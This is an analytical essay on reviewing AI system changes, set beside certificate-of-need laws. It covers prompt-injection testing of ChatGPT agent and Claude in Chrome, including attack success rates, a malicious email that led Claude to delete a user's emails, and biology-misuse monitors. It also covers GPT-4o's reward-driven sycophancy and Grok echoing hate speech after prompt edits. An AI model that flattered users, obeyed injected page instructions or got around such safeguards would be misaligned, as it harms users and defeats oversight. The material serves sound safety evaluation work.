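Defenders of the American laws now rely mostly on an argument about hospital finances. An American hospital has to treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay, and public insurance may pay it less than the care costs. The hospital covers these losses with profitable surgeries. If a surgery center opens nearby and takes the profitable patients, the hospital may have to close its maternity ward, or close altogether.

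This could well happen, but there's little evidence that certificate laws prevent it. Stratmann and colleagues found no increase in rural hospital closures after repeal, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out closures more than doubling. Both of the better studies on hospital profits found that the laws reduced them. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculated that operating margins in 2024 averaged 5.1% in states with the laws and 5.9% in states without them. If the laws don't improve hospital finances on average, they can rescue struggling hospitals only by helping them while holding back stronger ones, and almost nobody has studied whether they do.

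Defenders also say that the application process screens out unsafe newcomers, such as a surgery center with no plan for getting patients to a hospital in an emergency. The favorable results for care outside hospitals fit this explanation. But a state could inspect new centers for safety without asking whether the area needs them or letting competitors argue against them. The argument about hospital finances isn't about need either, since a community might badly need a surgery center that would hurt its hospital financially.

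### Evidence of need for an AI component

Norway's standard for cephalosporins carries over well to AI systems. Norway compared a new drug with the best existing treatment, which might be a very different drug. A developer can likewise test a new component by running the system on the same tasks with the component, without it, and with a less risky alternative. Imvaria's study of Fibresolve left out the less risky alternative.

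In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to schedule appointments. The assistant sometimes needs outside information, such as a clinic's opening hours or the bus timetable, so the developer proposes giving it a web browser. In tests, it completes 91% of tasks without the browser and 93% with it. The reviewer asks for a third test, in which a fixed lookup service for opening hours and timetables replaces the browser, and the assistant completes 92.5%.

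The browser appeared to add two percentage points, but the lookup service provides one and a half of them. The browser would therefore add only half a point, or 5 tasks in 1,000. To gain that, the hospital would let a system that handles patient data read web pages written by strangers.

Even the browser's half-point advantage is uncertain. Suppose the developer tested both versions on the same 1,000 tasks, and 15 tasks succeeded only with the browser and 10 only with the lookup service. The 95% confidence interval for the browser's advantage would run from about −0.5 to +1.5 points, so the browser might be no better than the lookup service. If the half-point advantage is real, the developer would need roughly 8,000 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming it.

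The reviewer should also look at which extra tasks the browser lets the assistant complete, because an average success rate doesn't show how important they are. If the assistant handles 200 tasks a day, half a percentage point is one task a day, which a receptionist could probably deal with by phone. If that task is usually finding an emergency bed for a transplant patient, it matters a great deal, though the developer might be able to add a list of available beds to the lookup service instead.

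Security rules apply a simpler version of the same idea. Under NIST's control *CM-7 Least Functionality*, an organization sets up each system to provide only the capabilities its mission requires, and prohibits or restricts functions and services on a list it draws up. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-7 Mappings*, also advises limiting each component to one function where feasible. A lookup service comes close to having one function. A browser can read any page, fill in forms and send data out, but the scheduling assistant needs only a small part of that.

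Least functionality goes further than least privilege because it restricts the functions themselves. Its weakness is that the organization decides which functions are essential. A hospital can satisfy the wording of the control by declaring web access essential to scheduling, so it is still worth comparing that access with the lookup service.

### Who should have to prove it

It makes sense for the developer to prove need, because it can easily run all three tests and a reviewer usually can't. But a developer who wants to ship a browser has no reason to build a good lookup service to compare it with, so the reviewer has to be able to name the alternative. The reviewer also has to be able to describe the need. Saying that the 737 MAX needed a correction to its handling is a much weaker claim than saying it needed MCAS as Boeing built it.

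When the evidence is mixed, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. In Matthew Mitchell's earlier review of certificate-of-need studies, about 51% of results suggested that repeal would improve matters and 49% suggested that it wouldn't. Critics can say that the case for the laws hasn't been proved. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that one can equally say that repeal is almost as likely to fail as to help.

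It is reasonable to demand proof of need for components that greatly increase the harm a system could do, such as a browser in a system with access to patient records. Demanding it for every small tool would be a mistake, because most tools can do little harm and developers have better uses for their time. A reviewer could accept evidence from competitors, who may know of a less risky alternative. But letting competitors demand hearings, as hospitals can, would give them an easy way to delay a rival.

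A need test is hardest to apply to general-purpose components. The developer of the scheduling assistant can test a browser only on tasks it has thought of, and those are mostly tasks the assistant already does. People may find better uses for the browser once they have it. But under a strict need test, reviewers would refuse to approve it because they lacked evidence that only its release could provide. Similarly, a formula based on past hospital use would show no need for a new service.

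Waiting to see whether people use the browser doesn't fully solve this, because heavy use isn't proof of need. Planners who worried about overbuilt hospitals understood that a hospital with spare beds may find patients to fill them. Similarly, an assistant with a browser will probably look things up online even when the lookup service has the answer. The developer would still have to take the tasks people used the browser for and run them again with the narrower tool.

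Norway's five-year limit suggests a way to do this. A reviewer could approve the browser for a fixed period and a limited group of users, and require the developer to repeat the comparison on tasks from real use before renewal. The developer would have time to discover uses that nobody had predicted, and the approval would lapse if none turned up. This works only if the harm during the trial is tolerable, so the developer would still need evidence of safety before giving anyone access.

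## Adding a browser to a language model: ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome

In the summer of 2025, two companies let their language models act on websites, an addition similar to the browser proposed for the invented scheduling assistant. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, and Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, since renamed Claude in Chrome, in late August. Each company reviewed its own product and published part of the evidence. OpenAI switched off or restricted some functions at launch, and Anthropic did not offer its product to most of its customers at first.

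### What OpenAI combined

OpenAI's safety document for the product, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), describes an agent that combines several tools. ChatGPT agent could carry out long research tasks online, as an earlier product called deep research did. It could also click and type in a remote browser taken from another product, Operator, run code in a terminal, and use connectors to read outside accounts such as a user's Google Drive. The underlying model was new but belonged to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

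OpenAI thought prompt injection could do more harm in ChatGPT agent than in its previous products, because the agent had access to more tools at once.

### The "High" rating in biology

OpenAI had updated its rules for such decisions three months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a system. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which then decides.

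In biology, "High" means that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the "High" safeguards. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor increases in capability could together exceed it. The FAA adds up small weight increases for much the same reason.

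The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended mainly on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, also found the agent's performance similar to that of models like o3.

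This suggests that the agent's advantage came from finding and combining sources rather than from knowing more biology. But the test had only ten questions, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which would make almost any new model look better. The product also seems to have changed during testing. Partway through, it stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on two other sets of questions. Those scores may be poor evidence of how the version OpenAI released performs.

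The browser also made testing harder because a model that can look up the answers to a test may score well without being able to solve the problems. OpenAI therefore focused its cybersecurity evaluation on results with browsing switched off, and concluded that the agent was about as capable as o3 and below the "High" threshold. Switching off browsing is a sensible way to measure the model's own skill, but an attacker would have the browser, so these tests left out part of what was being added.

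Because of the biology rating, OpenAI put two automatic monitors on all of the agent's traffic. The first picks out content about biology, and the second checks that content for dangerous assistance. In testing, the first found 96% of biology content. On deliberately difficult examples, the second caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content.

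Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute also attacked the safeguards and found seven universal methods of getting around early versions. OpenAI fixed all seven, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published the system card.

OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes about dangerous biological agents. On one quiz, those using ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and those without it averaged 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and didn't find one, but the study could have missed a smaller effect that was still worrying.

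### Leaving out memory

ChatGPT normally has a memory of past conversations. OpenAI disabled it for the agent at launch so that a prompt injection could not steal data from it. OpenAI also limited the terminal's internet access to downloading images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones, along with related information.

Leaving out a component is an unusually dependable safeguard because, unlike a filter, it works without having to recognize each attack. A hostile page can't extract memories the agent can't read. The terminal restriction is less complete, since download requests can also carry data out.

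The restrictions make the product less useful. Without memory, users have to repeat their preferences and explain their projects again. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how much usefulness was lost, and it said it might revisit both restrictions. Restoring memory would need its own review, because the evidence for the original release depended on the agent having no memory to steal from.

Disabling memory protected only one source of private data. The agent could still read connected accounts and use sites where the user had logged in. It therefore had all three properties that Meta's rule, published later that year, warns against combining without human approval or another reliable check.

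OpenAI added human checks to ChatGPT agent. The agent asks for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as banking or email sites, a "Watch Mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

### What OpenAI's tests found

The table gives some of OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent and for Operator, which had run on two different models. Higher is better.

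| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages (visual browser) | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Protected data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Protected data it would have had to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |

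Compared with Operator with o3, ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions and worse on every other measure in the table. In a third of cases, it failed to protect data it would have had to fetch, compared with a quarter for Operator. The agent would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points on that measure. OpenAI didn't report how many cases it used, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

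The data-protection results cover only the model, without the monitors, filters and confirmations around it. The complete system was presumably much safer, but OpenAI did not publish its attack success rate, the figure a reviewer would need most.

The evidence on confirmations is stronger for critical actions, such as payments, where the agent asked first at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI also thought that the 91% figure for all relevant actions was an underestimate. The agent passed all eight manual tests for accidentally sharing private data, but eight tests are too few to prove much. An agent that failed such tests 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight.

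Prompt injection isn't one of the three capabilities the Preparedness Framework tracks. The formal process therefore examined at length whether the agent could help someone make a biological weapon, but it set no passing score for resisting a hostile web page. OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it didn't publish a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether protecting data in 67% of cases was acceptable.

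### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes an early test in which a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific types of attack, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

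Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, where Claude asked for permission less often. By default, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could also control which sites Claude could access, and Anthropic blocked it from some high-risk categories of sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.

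Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It wanted trusted testers whose computers weren't used for anything safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. Anthropic argued that internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of real browsing, so it needed a pilot to find out which protections worked.

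The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic pointed out that 11.2% was lower than the rate for its existing computer-use feature, which lets Claude operate a computer from images of the screen. But Anthropic didn't give a maximum acceptable rate for either product.

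The pilot's small size limited the damage. Suppose each user opens 1,000 pages a month and one page in 100,000 is hostile. A thousand users would open ten hostile pages a month, and at a success rate of 11.2%, about one attack would succeed. With a million users, about 1,120 attacks would succeed each month.

By the same arithmetic, a pilot can't provide much evidence about rare attacks. Ten hostile pages are too few to estimate a success rate, and attackers have little reason to target a product with a thousand users. The pilot was probably more useful for learning what people wanted to do with the extension and how often the safeguards hindered them.

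### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wants. If each hostile page succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ pages succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a success rate of 1% and 100 hostile pages, this is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Most people won't come across 100 hostile pages, but an attacker can easily send 100 emails to the same inbox.

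Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which very strong attacks on an Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. (It is a coincidence that the measured figure for 100 attempts is also 63%.) The formula probably overestimates the average risk from repeated attempts because some targets resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly. It can also underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure.

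The rate also depends heavily on what the model is doing, so a company can't approve a browser based on a test in a coding tool. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

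A low attack success rate doesn't measure how serious the successful attacks are or how often users will encounter hostile pages. The rate also depends on which attacks the tester counts. Anthropic's more recent figures leave out attacks that the model never saw because it didn't open the page containing them. Leaving them out gives a fair measure of how well the model resists attacks, but the chance that a planted attack harms a user is lower than the reported rate.

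### From pilot to general release

Anthropic opened the extension to more people in steps. The table shows the attack success rates it published at each one, with safeguards on.

| Date | Step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Beta for all Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | No new figure in the announcement |
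| August 2026 | General release on all paid plans | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models |

These figures come from different tests, so the table doesn't measure a steady improvement. For the November figure, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The company described even a 1% success rate as a "meaningful risk" but went ahead with the beta.

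Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired the test developed for the pilot because attacks on the newest models no longer succeeded, even without the extra safeguards. The new test uses stronger attacks collected from professional testers. On that test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards from November 2025 had an attack success rate of 16.7%.

The model's attack success rate, 1.4% in November, was more than ten times as high nine months later. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the attacks and allowed the model to reason before acting, but the stronger attacks were probably the main cause of the increase. Users who got access in November were less protected than the published figure suggested. This is a general weakness of approving an addition based on its attack success rate, because the rate covers only the attacks known at the time and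 attackers will find others.

With the newer safeguards, no attacks on the new test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low-severity. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample, Opus 5 could still fail in up to 2.3% of all possible scenarios. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random, and they only need to find the ones where it fails.

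Changing the model can undo much of the progress. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic compared several models in the browser without safeguards. With reasoning turned on, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. A user who switched from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 in the same browser would depend far more on the safeguards.

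### OpenAI's figures in 2026

OpenAI published less about prompt injection for a time. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for spring 2026 models and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, including browsing, while OpenAI reported them only for connectors and Google published none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content on OpenAI's automated test, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan also tested the model on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an 8.5% chance that a persistent attacker succeeds is still far too high for an agent using a bank account unsupervised. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had dropped some older injection tests because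 recent models scored near the maximum on them.

The card also shows how much it helps to tell a model when to ask for confirmation. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of the time. With the confirmation policy in its instructions, this fell to 8.0%. For Astra, the policy made much less difference, reducing the rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, though this small increase may well be chance. Little of Astra's safety comes from the policy, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a safeguard that worked well with an old model will help a new one as much.

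### Evidence that the browser was needed

Neither company published evidence of need that would pass a test like the one Norway applied to medicines. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests tasks such as buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast or making slides about three competitors. Anthropic mentioned "appreciable improvements" when its staff used the extension for calendars, emails and expense reports, but gave no figures. It also argued that browser-using AI was inevitable because so much work happens in browsers. This may be a good reason to study the risks early, but it doesn't show that users need the product.

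The closest thing to a comparison with a less risky alternative is a test of factual questions in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent. The agent answered 91.4% correctly, while o3 with browsing answered 95.4%. OpenAI found that some of the agent's apparent mistakes came from flaws in the answer key, but there was still no sign that users needed the extra tools for simple questions. Any advantage the agent had would be on tasks that require clicking and typing, which the test didn't include.

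Anthropic made a better argument at the general release. Many work tools, such as internal dashboards, old software and suppliers' websites, have no direct connection to Claude, and a browser lets Claude use them. A narrower alternative either doesn't exist or would have to be built for each site. But this argument only justifies using the browser on those sites. To show a wider need, Anthropic could run the same office tasks with direct connections alone, with a browser that can only read pages, and with the full extension. After a year of real use, it should know which tasks to include.

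### Approval by the companies that install it

A company that installs Claude in Chrome is changing its own systems, so it has to decide for itself whether to allow the extension, even though Anthropic has decided to release it. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has controls that require organizations to document, test and approve changes to AI agents, skills and plugins. Under a control like this, someone in the company has to consider the extension before employees start using it. The company still has to decide what test results are good enough, and it probably can't run attack tests as thorough as Anthropic's.

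Since December 2025, Anthropic has let administrators turn the Claude for Chrome extension on or off for their whole organization and set lists of allowed and blocked sites. A company that needs Claude only for an old purchasing system could allow that site and nothing else. This would remove most of the web as a source of attacks, though a supplier could still put hostile text in a form that the system displays.

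The company would also need to notice when Anthropic changes the extension. With the general release, Claude began approving actions it considers safe without asking the user, after a classifier checks that each one matches the request. Users can switch this off. Anthropic tested this change against attacks but didn't publish a comparison with users approving actions themselves. The classifier may well do better than tired users who click "yes" without reading. But if the company approved the extension because employees would confirm each action, that approval doesn't cover the changed version, and the company should either review it or turn automatic approval off.

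## Small changes with large effects: the GPT-4o update and Grok's system prompt

A browser is such an obvious addition that a company will probably review it in some way before release. Routine changes are easier to approve without much scrutiny. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, both went badly wrong after changes that gave them no new tools. xAI blamed Grok's failures on changes that amounted to a few sentences of English.

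### What went into the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced better problem-solving, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

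To make an update like this, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them in one model and evaluates the result. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

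Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight $w$, the total score of an answer is

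$$w \times \text{main score} + (1-w) \times \text{user score}$$

Suppose that three changes each move 15% of the weight from the main signal to the users. After one change, the candid answer scores 0.925 and the flattering answer scores 0.73. After two, the candid answer still leads, 0.85 to 0.76. After all three, the flattering answer leads, 0.79 to 0.775, and training starts to favor flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would have missed the problem.

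### Why the tests looked good

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality. It also did well in the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the users who got the new version were also more likely to return to it every day.

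A model could raise all of these figures by flattering people. OpenAI had also just added thumbs ratings to the training, so an A/B test that counted them partly measured whether the model had learned to win approval. A larger test would only have measured this approval more precisely.

An average also hides harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its A/B test, but we would expect a test with 10,000 users to include about seven such people, and they might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agreed with their delusions.

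The tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, although OpenAI also checked how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### The warning from expert testers

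OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, the decision-makers had a clearer warning than OpenAI suggests.

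Releasing the update wasn't absurd, since a company that dropped every update that felt slightly wrong to somebody would reject many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed it for a week or two, with little harm to users, while somebody turned the testers' impression into a test. For example, they could have given the old and new versions a hundred bad business plans and counted how many each one praised.

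### Withdrawal, and the version that replaced it

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to act, and late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The first users had the faulty version for about five days.

The rollback restored a version from late March, which was also too flattering, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. If OpenAI had compared the new update with the March version for sycophancy before the release, it would therefore have measured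 only the increase.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. They don't link these cases to the April update, which was available so briefly that withdrawing it may have removed only a small part of the problem.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised changes to training, more testing by users before release and broader evaluations. Three days later, it published a longer account that set out changes to the launch review. The table lists the main ones with the public evidence for each.

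| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good | No blocked release appears in the release notes, which mostly record what OpenAI did release |
| Test for sycophancy before release | The system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports a sycophancy test |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Not visible from outside |
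| Sometimes let volunteers try a version before release | No such trial in the release notes for later personality updates |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Updates announced, usually without limitations |

The last promise is the easiest to check. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five updates to the tone or style of its faster ChatGPT models. None of the announcements lists a known limitation in the updated model's behaviour, though the one for May warns that a writing tool will be removed. A voice update in June 2025 came with a list of faults, such as unexpected changes in pitch.

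Small changes continued to have effects OpenAI hadn't intended. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the time one model spent thinking at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third. The release notes mention this only in their February 4 entry, when OpenAI restored the third setting.

There is better evidence that OpenAI improved its monitoring. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated tools had detected more responses with flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of responses. The rollback was quick, but it came after the update had reached users.

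OpenAI's promise about blocking a release that users like is the harder one to keep. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI may have kept its promise anyway, but it still faced the pressure that had favored the April release.

### Grok's unauthorized edit

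Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags it in a post. Early on May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

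xAI explained late on Thursday that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorized. It already had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that this process "was circumvented". xAI fixed the fault the same day, after a few hours according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. It didn't explain how the person had been able to make the change or why nobody at the company noticed at first.

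A similar incident had occurred in February, when Grok's responses revealed an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company removed it once users pointed it out.

After the May incident, xAI promised three controls in a statement quoted by IT-Online. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. A monitoring team would work around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

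### The July episode

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI had changed two sets of Grok's instructions within a few days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI edited the published system prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that ran before Grok answered a post.

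xAI blamed the second change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation that the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. To find the harmful ones, the company ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together, according to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

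This explanation is plausible because an instruction to match a post's tone is harmless in a friendly conversation but dangerous in a hateful one. But xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much the published edit contributed.

xAI said the underlying model wasn't responsible, according to JNS. On July 12, however, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying foundation model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). The prompt and the model probably both played a part, since an instruction can only bring out behavior the model is capable of. This is another reason to retest prompts after a model swap.

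The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. California time on July 8. xAI says it saw the bad responses that morning. If it meant morning in California, xAI took at least three hours to stop them, despite having promised a monitoring team in May.

Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's history of published prompts. Anyone checking Grok's instructions there would have missed a line that xAI itself considered harmful. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use instead of relying on someone to copy it. xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and promised to publish the new prompt. It published some further edits that month, including an instruction, described by Willison, for Grok to stop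 basing its opinions on Musk's.

### Which part of the review failed

OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, but its main evidence was users' approval, which showed whether people liked the model but very little about whether it was good for them. Testing for the specific harm would fix this.

OpenAI also overruled a warning from its testers. Better tests would have made this less likely, but some problems will always lack a test, so the company needs a rule about who can stop a release on judgment alone. Its promise to block releases on qualitative signals could be that rule if a tester's objection stops the release until someone answers it. The promise would change little if the same managers can still weigh the objection against usage figures and release the update anyway.

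The May edit to Grok never reached review, so neither of those remedies would have helped. xAI had a written review process, but an employee could change the live prompt without going through it. The deployment software should block any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. xAI's promise of additional checks suggests something like this, but the company gave no details.

The July update is harder to classify because xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed it. Someone may well have checked that the code worked without noticing that it changed the instructions Grok received. If so, a check on prompt edits wouldn't have caught the change, because it was made in the code.

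### Choosing a screening rule

The size of an edit is easy to measure, but it can't reliably show how risky a change to a language model is, because one sentence can alter every answer. The researcher Alex Mahadevan told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Size is a better guide in ordinary office software, where correcting a sentence on the help page is safer than rewriting the payment system.

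The size of a repair is an equally poor predictor of how well it will work. OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt reduced much of the sycophancy overnight, while Musk spent hours editing Grok's system prompt without solving the problem.

A company could instead screen changes by component type, by how much they alter the system's behavior in a quick test, or by whether they give the system new permissions. The table applies each rule to the three incidents.

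| Screening rule | GPT-4o, April | Grok, May | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Could pass as "subtle" | Could pass as a small text edit | Could pass as a routine code update |
| Type of component | Full review for any retrained model | Full review for any prompt edit, if nobody can bypass it | Full review only if the rule covers code that adds instructions |
| Measured change in behavior | Full review if the test measures flattery | Full review almost certain | Full review likely if the test includes hateful threads |
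| Permissions gained | No review | No review | No review |

The rule based on type, which sends every new model and every prompt edit to full review, is the simplest and the hardest to argue with. However, it can be hard to decide which type a change belongs to. The July change was made to code, for example, but it altered the prompt. A better version of the rule covers anything that alters the text the model receives, whichever file it comes from. A company can enforce this with a program that assembles the complete prompt before and after each update and compares the two. In July, that comparison would have shown three unexpected sentences.

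But full review of every change, even a corrected comma, would be slow, and staff would learn to find ways around it. Requiring it also does nothing to improve the review itself, since OpenAI did review the GPT-4o update and released it anyway.

To screen by behavior, the company runs the old and new versions on the same questions and sends the change to full review if the answers differ too much. This would have worked very well on Grok's May fault, since answers about South Africa to questions about baseball are easy to spot. With 50 independent questions, a fault that affects 10% of answers escapes about 0.5% of the time, but one that affects 0.1% of answers escapes 95% of the time. A short test therefore catches gross faults and little else. (Repeating it for every small edit brings in the problem of lucky passes that affects medical algorithms.)

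Differences in behavior are also hard to interpret when the developer wants the behavior to change. OpenAI intended the GPT-4o update to change the model's personality, so it would have learned nothing new from a test showing only that many answers were different, and someone had to think of measuring flattery specifically.

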